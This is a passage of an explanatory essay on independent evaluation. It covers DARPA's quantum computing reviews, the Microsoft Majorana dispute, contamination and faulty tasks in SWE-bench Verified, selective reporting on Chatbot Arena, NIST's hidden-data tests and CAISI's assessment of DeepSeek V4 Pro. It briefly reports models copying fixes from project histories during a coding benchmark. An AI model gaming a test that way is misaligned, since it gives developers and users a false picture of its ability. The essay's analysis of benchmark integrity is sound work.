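DARPA defends this secrecy on the grounds that companies hand over proprietary information, which its testers must sign strict agreements to protect. This is a good reason to keep the designs secret. Companies would be unlikely to open their laboratories if rivals could read the resulting reports, and without that access the testers would know little more than anyone else. The argument for withholding every conclusion is weaker, since DARPA could, for instance, publish the most common causes of failure without naming the companies. Companies can probably publish what they like about themselves, because DARPA does not expect to restrict the release of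 their own data, so favourable results are more likely to become public than unfavourable ones.

Outside scientists were able to repeat and review the Bureau's work on AD-X2, but they have no comparable way to check DARPA's judgement of a quantum computing plan.

### Selection as an endorsement

DARPA insists that QBI is not a competition and that perhaps no participant has a path to a useful computer. Companies nevertheless present selection as a success in itself. When DARPA announced the October 2026 promotions, IonQ's chief executive, Niccolo de Masi, called his company's place "a significant vote of confidence" in its technology. Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, said in an IBM press release (2026) that advancing "validates the strength" of IBM's path to a fault-tolerant machine. Breaking Defense had already described the large Stage A intake as a vote of confidence in the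 industry.

The companies have a point, because IBM and IonQ had by then been through two rounds of examination by people whose job was to find fatal flaws, which is better evidence than a company's own road map. But Stage C tests whether the machine can be built and will work, and a company starting that stage has not passed it.

Reports written for investors can make selection look like a large sale, as in Prior's *IonQ (NYSE: IONQ) Secures Up To $300 Million DARPA Deal* (2026). The $300 million is a ceiling, and IonQ said that any money beyond an initial amount depended on future budgets and further decisions by DARPA. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, put the new funding for all four companies at about $200 million, according to *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026). That averages $50 million each, a sixth of the figure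 in Prior's headline.

DARPA has contributed to the confusion. Altepeter had promised to vouch for companies that survived, and when DARPA chose Microsoft and PsiQuantum for the final stage, he said that both had undergone "an incredibly rigorous and deeply technical analysis". MeriTalk reported this in an article that also covered Microsoft's new chip, and a reader could easily conclude that DARPA had confirmed the chip worked.

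### Microsoft's disputed qubit

Microsoft is the hardest case for QBI because many physicists doubt that it has made even one qubit of the kind it plans to use. The company wants to store information in Majorana quasiparticles, which are collective states of electrons in very cold superconducting wires. In theory, these "topological" qubits would resist noise far better than others. PostQuantum puts the promised error rate at about one in a million operations, compared with one in a thousand for conventional qubits, so error correction would need far fewer physical qubits. The qubits would have this advantage only if the electrons are in the topological state.

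Physicists' suspicion stems partly from 2021, when a team affiliated with Microsoft retracted a 2018 *Nature* paper that had claimed evidence for these quasiparticles. In February 2025 Microsoft announced a chip called Majorana 1. The accompanying *Nature* paper acknowledged that the measurements did not determine whether the detected states were topological (The Washington Times, 2025). *Microsoft's quantum computing breakthrough questioned by experts* (Nolan, 2025) quoted the physicist John Preskill's objection that Microsoft had described a test for a topologically protected qubit, but there was no public evidence that it had succeeded. Chetan Nayak, who leads the Microsoft team, presented more data to the American Physical Society that March, but many of the physicists who attended still had doubts, according to Rini.

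Microsoft unveiled Majorana 2 on 2 June 2026. The company had replaced the aluminium superconductor with lead, reported that its qubit now lasted between 20 seconds and a minute, and brought forward its target for a practical quantum computer to 2029. PostQuantum's *Microsoft's Majorana 2 Chip Achieves 20-Second Parity Lifetime* regards the improvement in materials as real but the existence of a topological qubit as unresolved. A complete demonstration requires two complementary kinds of measurement, and Microsoft had reported only one on the new chip. Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, objected that all the data seemed to come from one device. He said in Scientific American's *Microsoft's new quantum computer chip has a fundamental problem* that a striking result from a single device may be a random artefact that never recurs.

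Three weeks later *Nature* published a formal critique by Legg. He argued that Microsoft's signals might come from noise or ordinary electronic effects, and that the company's data did not clearly show the superconducting gap that a topological qubit needs. He also reported coding errors in the procedure Microsoft used to identify the topological state. In a reply published alongside the critique, Microsoft said its measurements justified its claim. Sergey Frolov, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh and a long-standing critic, said the Microsoft paper had "no scientific value" and probably needed to be retracted.

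In a statement to the press, Nayak said DARPA had moved Microsoft into QBI's final phase "after independently evaluating our results", including unpublished ones, according to Scientific American's *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up*. PostQuantum called this argument a category error, comparable to treating admission to an exam as a pass. DARPA (2025) announced its choice of Microsoft on 6 February 2025, sixteen months before Majorana 2 and Legg's critique appeared, so the decision cannot be evidence about data that Microsoft collected later.

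Microsoft's place in Stage C may be evidence about the earlier work, since DARPA's team had been examining the company since the beginning of 2023 and may have seen better results than Microsoft has published. But if Microsoft's physics is right, its computer might grow much faster than its rivals', and DARPA, whose mission is to prevent technological surprises, could reasonably spend money to check an unlikely idea with such a large payoff. PostQuantum suggests both explanations. DARPA could have kept Microsoft in the programme whether it believes in the qubit or gives it, say, a one-in-five chance.

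Microsoft is at least submitting its work to a test it could fail. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *DARPA is about to get close to Microsoft's biggest quantum gamble yet* that the company has agreed to give DARPA on-site access to its latest hardware at a new research centre in Maryland. If the testers can take their own measurements on several devices, they can address Legg's complaint directly. DARPA had presented no final results by late November, according to Savenko's (2026) Russian-language report, *Microsoft заявила о квантовом прорыве*. Meanwhile, Microsoft and Atom Computing plan to deliver a quantum computer with about 1,200 neutral-atom physical qubits to Denmark by early 2027.

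### Paying and helping the companies under test

DARPA also helps the companies it tests. In Stage A, its testers tell companies what is wrong with their concepts, and the companies revise them before submitting the final version. Stage C, whose full name is "Validation and Co-Design", allows the government to work with a company on applications and algorithms where appropriate. Such help is useful if the aim is to get a working computer, and a tester who understands a design well enough to improve it can probably also find its weak points. But testers who have spent three years improving a machine may find it harder to conclude that it will never work.

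The Department of War also has money at stake. By October 2026 DARPA had invested more than $650 million in prospective suppliers of quantum computers, not counting the $200 million for the four new Stage C companies. PsiQuantum had an agreement with DARPA for $125 million. In the announcement of the new Stage C funding, the department's Office of Strategic Capital also made a conditional commitment to lend PsiQuantum about $150 million. If DARPA's team now found a fatal flaw in PsiQuantum's design, its own department's loan would be at risk. The Commerce Department had a similar conflict of interest over AD-X2.

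DARPA answers that the individual testers have nothing to gain. Most work for public laboratories and research centres, and Altepeter said that on government salaries they were "definitely not going to get rich". An organisation that joins the test team may be barred from entering QBI as a contestant, and DARPA may require it to disclose its role when it bids for other government work on quantum computers. DARPA also limits how long its programme managers serve, partly so that newcomers will challenge old assumptions. Altepeter left under that rule, although his successor had been his deputy since QBI began.

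These rules deal with personal conflicts of interest better than with the programme's own. Altepeter planned for QBI to cost more than $1 billion, but said that if no proposal was good enough, "we won't spend anything". A programme whose budget depends on companies passing has a reason to pass them. It also has a reason to fail them, because every company that reaches Stage C can claim a large share of a limited budget. In February 2025 Altepeter was already worried that more companies would qualify than he could fund, and said his team was "definitely trying to eliminate companies".

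## Contaminated benchmarks and NIST's tests on hidden data

Unlike the quantum computers that DARPA evaluates, AI models already exist, so outsiders can test them directly. But many of the best-known benchmarks are contaminated. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes bugs in real software. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and developers came to report their scores on it routinely when announcing new models. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped reporting these scores and advised other developers to do the same.

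### How the answers reach the models

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, such as Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Users of these projects report faults in public posts called issues. A programmer then writes a patch, a change to the code that fixes the fault, and usually adds automatic tests to check it. The benchmark gives the model the text of the issue and a copy of the project's code from before the patch. After the model has edited the code, the grading software runs the tests that the original patch was meant to satisfy and others that check that nothing else has broken. The edited code has to pass all of them.

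The original SWE-bench came out in 2023 with 2,294 tasks, some of which were unfair or impossible. To make the Verified version, OpenAI took 1,699 of them, had three software engineers examine each one, and kept 500.

The model cannot see the patch or the tests while it works, but both are on the public internet, and developers train models on code from the same sites. A developer can contaminate a model without downloading the benchmark. Once Django accepts a patch, later copies of Django usually contain it, so a model trained on a recent copy has probably been trained on the answer. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) studied six benchmarks of this kind and found more than 85% of their source projects in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models.

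### OpenAI's evidence of recall

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first saw signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task need a setting named "edit_only", which the issue does not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1.

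OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to probe a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on every task. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to draw out details that its own prompts had not supplied. All three models reproduced some patches or task descriptions. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini, given only a task's identifier, produced the exact change to Django's rule for valid usernames. GPT-5 had access to the real patch, so its prompts could have contained hints. OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

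These examples show that the models had memorised some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not say how many. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a group of mostly newer models recalled such tasks. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece and noted any correct detail that a model gave before they had revealed it. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled actual code from the patch or details of the tests. The lower figure is better evidence of memorisation, because the higher one also counts naming the faulty file, which a programmer who knew Django well could sometimes do too.

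### How researchers detect contamination

One method is to write new tasks that are as hard as the old ones and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. The company Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. The researchers matched the two sets on number of steps and size of answers, then tested both on people. When annotators were shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

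Zhang and colleagues originally reported that accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new problems. In their revised version, last updated in November 2024, the largest fall is 8%. The accuracy of frontier models hardly fell. Even Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so memorisation had inflated its score but did not account for most of it.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a later variation on this method, used templates to generate new versions of GSM8k problems. It reported that all 25 models tested did worse on the new versions, and presented this as a sign that the models could not really reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-evaluated 20 open-weight models and argued that this conclusion had weak statistical support. In any matched test, a small difference in difficulty between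 the two sets of problems looks just like contamination. Matched tests can also miss a problem, because a developer that trains its model on thousands of similar arithmetic exercises will raise its scores on both sets, and no gap will appear.

Researchers can also compare real tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave two Claude models only the text of an issue and asked which files the programmers had edited, which should be nearly impossible to answer without seeing the project. The models named every edited file for 63–65% of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, but for only 8–12% of 50 tasks from September 2025, after both models' cutoffs. The gap partly reflects how many files each patch changed, because naming three files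 is harder than naming one. When the researchers required only one correct file, the figures were still far apart, at 71–73% and 30–34%.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, ran a similar test on ten models and excluded tasks where the issue itself names the file. Accuracy on the remaining tasks was 50–70% on SWE-bench Verified and 31–47% on tasks from seven other popular projects. Models had very probably trained on those projects too, so general familiarity with famous code does not easily explain the gap. A comparison by date can still mislead, because programmers may have fixed the easy faults first and left harder ones for later. It also depends on the developer giving an accurate cutoff, and later rounds of training can add newer material.

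Another way to check for contamination is to show a model the beginning of a test item and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Liang and colleagues gave eight models the lines of code just before each change in the original patch, without describing the fault. OpenAI's o3-mini reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 31.6%. Some matches may be guesses, since a patch can be as short as one predictable line. The method misses contamination if a model has learned how a fix works but writes it differently, or if its developer has trained it not to recite text.

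*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes detecting memorised solutions by checking whether a model gives the same one in many separate sessions, on the assumption that its solutions will vary if it works them out. This requires only the model's answers, but a model would also give the same answer every time on an easy task with one natural solution.

The most direct evidence comes from searching the training data, which few developers publish. Prathifkumar and colleagues cite an earlier search that found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the data for StarCoder, an open coding model. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports finding exact copies of puzzles from the ZebraLogic logic test in the training data for Olmo 3, another fully open model. Exact searches miss paraphrases and translations, so the researchers also looked for passages with similar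 meaning, though they could examine only a sample of the main training data. Even a complete search would show only that the training data included a task, which the model may not have retained.

Outsiders cannot search the training data of the leading commercial models, so they have to rely on the developer to check for contamination. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three SWE-bench tests for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and left the suspect tasks out of its headline scores.

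### How much contamination adds to a score

A model may remember an answer that it could have worked out anyway, so the share of memorised tasks does not equal the error in its score. Wu and colleagues tried to measure the error by removing the tasks that a model had probably seen. They tested whether the model could complete rare passages from a project, which would show that the project was in its training data. They then checked whether the patch was still in the project's code at the training cutoff. On open models whose training data they could inspect, the method wrongly flagged about one clean task in ten. They could not run this check on closed models.

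After they removed the flagged tasks, the best score by a system using GPT-4, from 2023, fell from 22.4% to 12.9%, and the best score by one using Claude 4, from 2025, fell from 76.8% to 70.1%. However, the remaining tasks were harder on average. Applying the Claude 4 system's success rates on clean tasks at each level of difficulty to the original mix of 500 gives a score of 73.9%, so the harder mix caused more than half of the apparent fall. The same adjustment gives 15.0% for the GPT-4 system. Contamination therefore seems to have had a large effect in 2023 and a fairly small one by 2025. Wu and colleagues also report that the leading systems lost more than a fifth of their score on tasks that take a person one to four hours, but for most of these systems that finding is based on only 25 clean tasks.

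Chen and colleagues disguised the existing tasks by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, and reordering and partly rewriting the code, while making sure that the programs behaved as before. Three models' scores fell by between 6.0 and 11.2 percentage points. A fourth model's score fell by 14.4 points, but the researchers had tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the decline. Its effect is hard to interpret, because knowing Django's usual names is also a legitimate skill for a programmer.

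To check whether the disguise itself made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise did not add difficulty, but the evidence is weak. The same model had lost about a quarter of its score on SWE-bench Verified, and a similar loss here would be only about 4 percentage points, which could easily go undetected with 110 tasks.

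Some newer models still reproduce code from memory. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asked models to build whole programs from a specification and compared the results with the originals in runs of 12 tokens, the words and symbols that make up code. For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, more than half of these runs matched the original on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks. Eight other models never reached that level.

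### Faulty tasks

A benchmark can also give wrong scores because its tasks are faulty, even if no model has seen them. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required details missing from the issue, such as the name of a new function, or that checked for fixes to other problems. OpenAI had chosen the tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but 82 tasks are 16% of the 500. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Contamination and faulty tasks make each other worse, because a model that remembers the patch can meet requirements missing from the issue.

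Other faults raise scores by letting wrong answers through. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stricter tests and ran them on 11,041 patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from 30 leading systems. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. An earlier study of three systems, cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), put the share of wrong patches at 7.8%. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

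OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. It withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models were copying fixes from the projects' histories. Fresh tasks alone would not prevent this kind of cheating, which happens during the test.

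### Reporting the best of many private runs

Developers can also inflate a score on a sound, uncontaminated test by running it many times and publishing only the best result. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model and each score has a random error of 4 points. The highest score will be about 8 points too high on average.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused the website Chatbot Arena of allowing this. Visitors to the site put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks models by the votes. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, and that developers could choose which scores to make public. To show how much chance matters, they entered two identical copies of one model, which finished 17 points apart. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI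 had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received less than a third. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

LMArena, the organisation behind the site, replied that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could use it. It added that a released model keeps collecting new votes, so the effect of a lucky start soon fades. This is a good answer to the problem of chance, but a developer that tries 27 distinct versions can still pick the one that best suits the site's voters. LMArena also disputed some of the figures, as did a Google researcher, Armand Joulin, who said his company had submitted only one version of its Gemma 3 model for testing before release.

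Another weakness is that the ranked model may not be the one the public gets. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place on LMArena was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made this clearer.

### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST had long used a method that deals with several of these problems. It has tested face recognition software since the early 2000s, and continuously since 2017. Vendors send NIST a working copy of their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs that the vendors never see, including visa photographs and police mugshots. It publishes the results under the vendors' names. A vendor could still learn something about the hidden photographs by submitting many versions and comparing the scores, so NIST limits how often each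 vendor may submit.

In 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST reported tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs of 8 million people. When comparing two photographs, many algorithms mistook two Asian or African American people for the same person 10 to 100 times as often as they did two white people. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the developers' training data was part of the cause.

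The Federal Trade Commission later used NIST's published scores to challenge one vendor's advertising, though NIST had not set out to check that vendor's claims. IntelliVision, a Californian company, claimed that its software was among the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias. In a complaint issued in December 2024, the FTC pointed out that the algorithms IntelliVision had sent to NIST were not among the 100 most accurate, and that their error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. IntelliVision settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable tests to support them.

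NIST tests the software a vendor chooses to send, which may differ from the product the vendor sells. Meta's experimental model also illustrates this gap in the method.

### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST extended this approach to general AI models in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Participation is voluntary. Organisations with suitable unpublished data can supply a dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST keeps the data hidden and scores every model the same way. The three initial tests require a model to interpret images.

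| Field | Task | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Basic steps in controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Genomics | Checking images of differences between human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Recognising emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost, which combines missed events and false alarms |

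The tests have enough trials to give fairly precise scores. If a model makes errors on 10% of the 10,000 genome trials, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, assuming the trials are independent.

AITE has produced very little so far. NIST launched it with results from one model. NIST's *AITE Overview* identifies the model only as "Example Model 1", an open-source release from autumn 2025, and does not give its scores. Testing of submitted models was due to begin in August 2026. In the first of four phases, NIST plans to accept a "very limited number" of further tests and models. It plans to offer hundreds of tasks eventually but has set no dates for the later phases.

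The rules address selective reporting. NIST says it will post results for all submitted systems and name the organisations that submitted them, so a developer should not be able to enter 27 versions and reveal only one. The developer can still decline to enter if it expects a poor result, or test many versions internally and submit the best.

AITE also does not start from developers' claims. NIST's test could refute a company's claim that its model is the best at reading genome images, but most claims about frontier models concern skills such as programming, which the initial tests do not cover. NIST warns against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones.

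### What secrecy costs

People could find the faults in SWE-benchVerified because its tasks were public. A hidden test probably contains mistakes too, but if a developer scores poorly on AITE and blames a faulty task, outsiders won't be able to tell who is right. The data supplier also knows the answers, which would give it an unfair advantage if it entered its own model.

As a compromise, GSM1k's creators kept the problems private but committed to publishing them by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open-source models reached 95%. NIST could likewise publish tasks it no longer uses, or let outside experts inspect current ones in confidence, much as the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the Bureau's battery tests.

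Test questions are also hard to keep secret when a model runs on its developer's computers, because testers have to send them to the company. The company could keep the questions, work out the answers and train its next model on them. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem with commercial models. They thought companies did not usually train on such questions, but they held back some extra problems in case the others leaked. The US testing centre takes the same risk whenever it uses its private PortBench tasks on a model hosted by its developer.

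Face recognition vendors avoid this problem by giving NIST their software. AITE offers to protect submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified. That may not satisfy a developer whose business depends on keeping its model's parameters secret. If the leading companies refuse to hand over copies of their models, NIST will have to send its questions to their computers or limit its tests to open-weight models and models from smaller developers.

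## The US evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released V4 Pro as an open-weight model on 23 April 2026. CAISI could therefore run a copy on cloud servers it controlled, without sending its private test questions to DeepSeek. In its evaluation, published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) rated V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the US frontier and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. CAISI read DeepSeek's own data as placing the model level with US models that were only two months old.

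### What DeepSeek had claimed

DeepSeek described V4 Pro more modestly than the model's benchmark scores suggest. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, V4 Pro was rated 3206 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, against 3168 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and it solved 93.5% of the LiveCodeBench programming tasks, against 88.8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It scored slightly below both models on a February 2026 mathematics contest. Judged by these numbers alone, the three models seem about equal.

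*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, says that V4 Pro fell marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks, suggesting that it trailed the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months". On agent tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps, DeepSeek's internal tests put V4 Pro close to Opus 4.5, which was then five months old.

CAISI therefore tested a stronger claim than the one DeepSeek had stated. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* then reported that DeepSeek itself claimed parity with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The company's and the agency's assessments were six months apart on that reading, and two to five months apart on DeepSeek's actual wording. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* also said the model felt further behind than DeepSeek admitted.

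The claim of parity would fail if V4 Pro scored clearly lower than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 under the same conditions. DeepSeek's own estimate would fail if a US model had reached V4 Pro's level before late October 2025.

### Nine benchmarks in five fields

CAISI used two tests that it describes as held-out and uncontaminated. One is PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes, so a score of 44% does not mean that the model completed 44% of the conversions. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. A limited number of outside parties may have seen the semi-private part.

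CAISI also built CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles known as "capture the flag" challenges. The remaining tests cover software repair, science questions and school mathematics contests.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
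| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 41% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held-out) | 79% | no score | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 90% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 92% | 94% | 96% |
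| Overall | IRT score, with 95% interval | 1260 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI ran V4 Pro at its maximum reasoning effort with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check its setup for mistakes, it repeated DeepSeek's test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and got 90.4%, close to the 90.1% DeepSeek had reported. The close match is good evidence that the model was answering questions properly. It is weaker evidence that the setup worked for PortBench or the hacking puzzles, where the software must also pass commands and results back and forth correctly for a long time.

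On those longer tasks, every model worked inside the same simple agent program, which comes with the open-source testing software Inspect and lets the model think, run a command, read the result and repeat. CAISI capped each attempt at 1 million "weighted tokens" on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. Each token the model writes counts in full, each distinct token it reads counts 23%, and every token it reads, including repeats, counts a further 2%. For example, an agent that wrote 300,000 tokens and read 1 million distinct ones, but 20 million in total because it reread its own history, would use 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens.

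CAISI says it committed to the whole suite beforehand and did not choose benchmarks by their results, but its report does not include a dated plan that outsiders could check. Five of the nine tests came from its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, but the three on which V4 Pro did worst were all new. CAISI had a good reason to add harder tests, since several models now score above 90% on the old ones. It used two of those three new tests again in July.

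### Where the gap appears

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 33.5 percentage points on the two held-out tests and 9 points on the seven public ones. It trailed Opus 4.6 by 16.5 points on the held-out tests and about 1 point on the public ones. This pattern could result from contamination or from the developer choosing flattering benchmarks for its report.

The scores give little support to contamination as the main cause. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, yet V4 Pro's gap to GPT-5.5 was widest there, at 39 points. GPT-5.4 mini, a small US model, scored 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, close to V4 Pro's 74% and 44%. If V4 Pro's lower score on PortBench shows that DeepSeek trained on the public test, the same argument applies to OpenAI. A simpler explanation is that PortBench separates strong models from weaker ones, whereas SWE-bench Verified, with its faulty and partly memorised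 tasks, no longer does.

The dispute about parity depends on three of the nine tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. V4 Pro averaged 41% on these, while Opus 4.6 averaged 56%. On the other six, V4 Pro was slightly ahead, at 87.8% to 87.2%. DeepSeek's report included none of these three tests, so its readers would have missed the difference.

CAISI was also selective in presenting this contrast. Half of its chart showed the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, and the other half showed only the CAISI benchmarks "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". A chart of the full suite would have made the models look closer.

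### Item response theory

CAISI combined the results with a method based on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

The chance of success is 50% when a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, and it rises towards 100% the further ability exceeds difficulty. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Because it estimates how hard each task is, it can compare models that did not all take the same tests.

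The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). Task difficulty cancels out of the ratio between two models' odds, so that ratio is the same on every task. CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where an increase of 400 points multiplies the odds by 10. An increase of 200 points multiplies them by the square root of 10, about 3.2, which CAISI rounds to three.

GPT-5.5 scores 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and 61% of the time on one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on the difference is √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points, so the odds ratio is between 11 and 18. Opus 4.6's lead of 199 points over V4 Pro is also well outside the margin of error, so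 the claim of parity fails on this suite. V4 Pro's lead of 51 points over GPT-5.4 mini is within the margin of 54.

These margins do not account for the choice of tests. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, then divided each field's weight equally among its benchmarks. Of V4 Pro's nine tests, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each get a fifth of the weight and PortBench gets a tenth, so the three tests where V4 Pro did worst carry half of the total weight. Their real influence is probably greater, because tasks that a model nearly always solves provide little information about its ability. The information from one task is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. This product is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and only 0.04 when it is 96%.

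The cyber result is the weakest part of the score because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 puzzles, without saying how many, and used the IRT model to estimate its results on the rest. A smaller gap is that CAISI does not explain how it fitted PortBench, which awards partial credit, into a formula that treats each answer as right or wrong.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. V4 Pro outscored Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but scored far below it on PortBench. The overall score would mislead a customer who needs a model for mathematics.

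### How 800 points became eight months

CAISI plotted each model's score against its release date and drew straight trend lines through the US and Chinese frontier models. The lag is how much earlier the US line reached a given score. CAISI also named GPT-5 as the US model closest to V4 Pro. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, eight and a half months before V4 Pro.

V4 Pro's margin of 28 points has little effect on the estimate. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the US frontier gained roughly 200 points in the six months to Opus 4.6, or 33 a month. At that rate, 28 points represent less than a month of progress. The choice of benchmarks matters much more, and two comparisons with CAISI's other reports make the estimate look fragile.

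In December 2025, CAISI published GPT-5's scores on four of the nine tests. V4 Pro beat them all:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0% | 74% |
| GPQA | 86.9% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 91.9% | 97% |

CAISI may have changed its setup in the meantime, which would affect the comparison. But V4 Pro can match GPT-5 overall only if it did worse on some of the other tests.

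The other comparison is with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 averaged 76.8% on eight tests and V4 Pro averaged 75.3%. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which was released four months later. GLM-5.2 did better on the hacking puzzles, which carry a lot of weight. CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2, a test V4 Pro had done badly on, from its calculation by then. A four-month gap between models with such similar scores suggests that "about eight months" could easily have been six under another reasonable choice of tests.

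The lag between release dates may also understate how far apart the laboratories' unreleased models are. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*.

### Private tests and a simple agent

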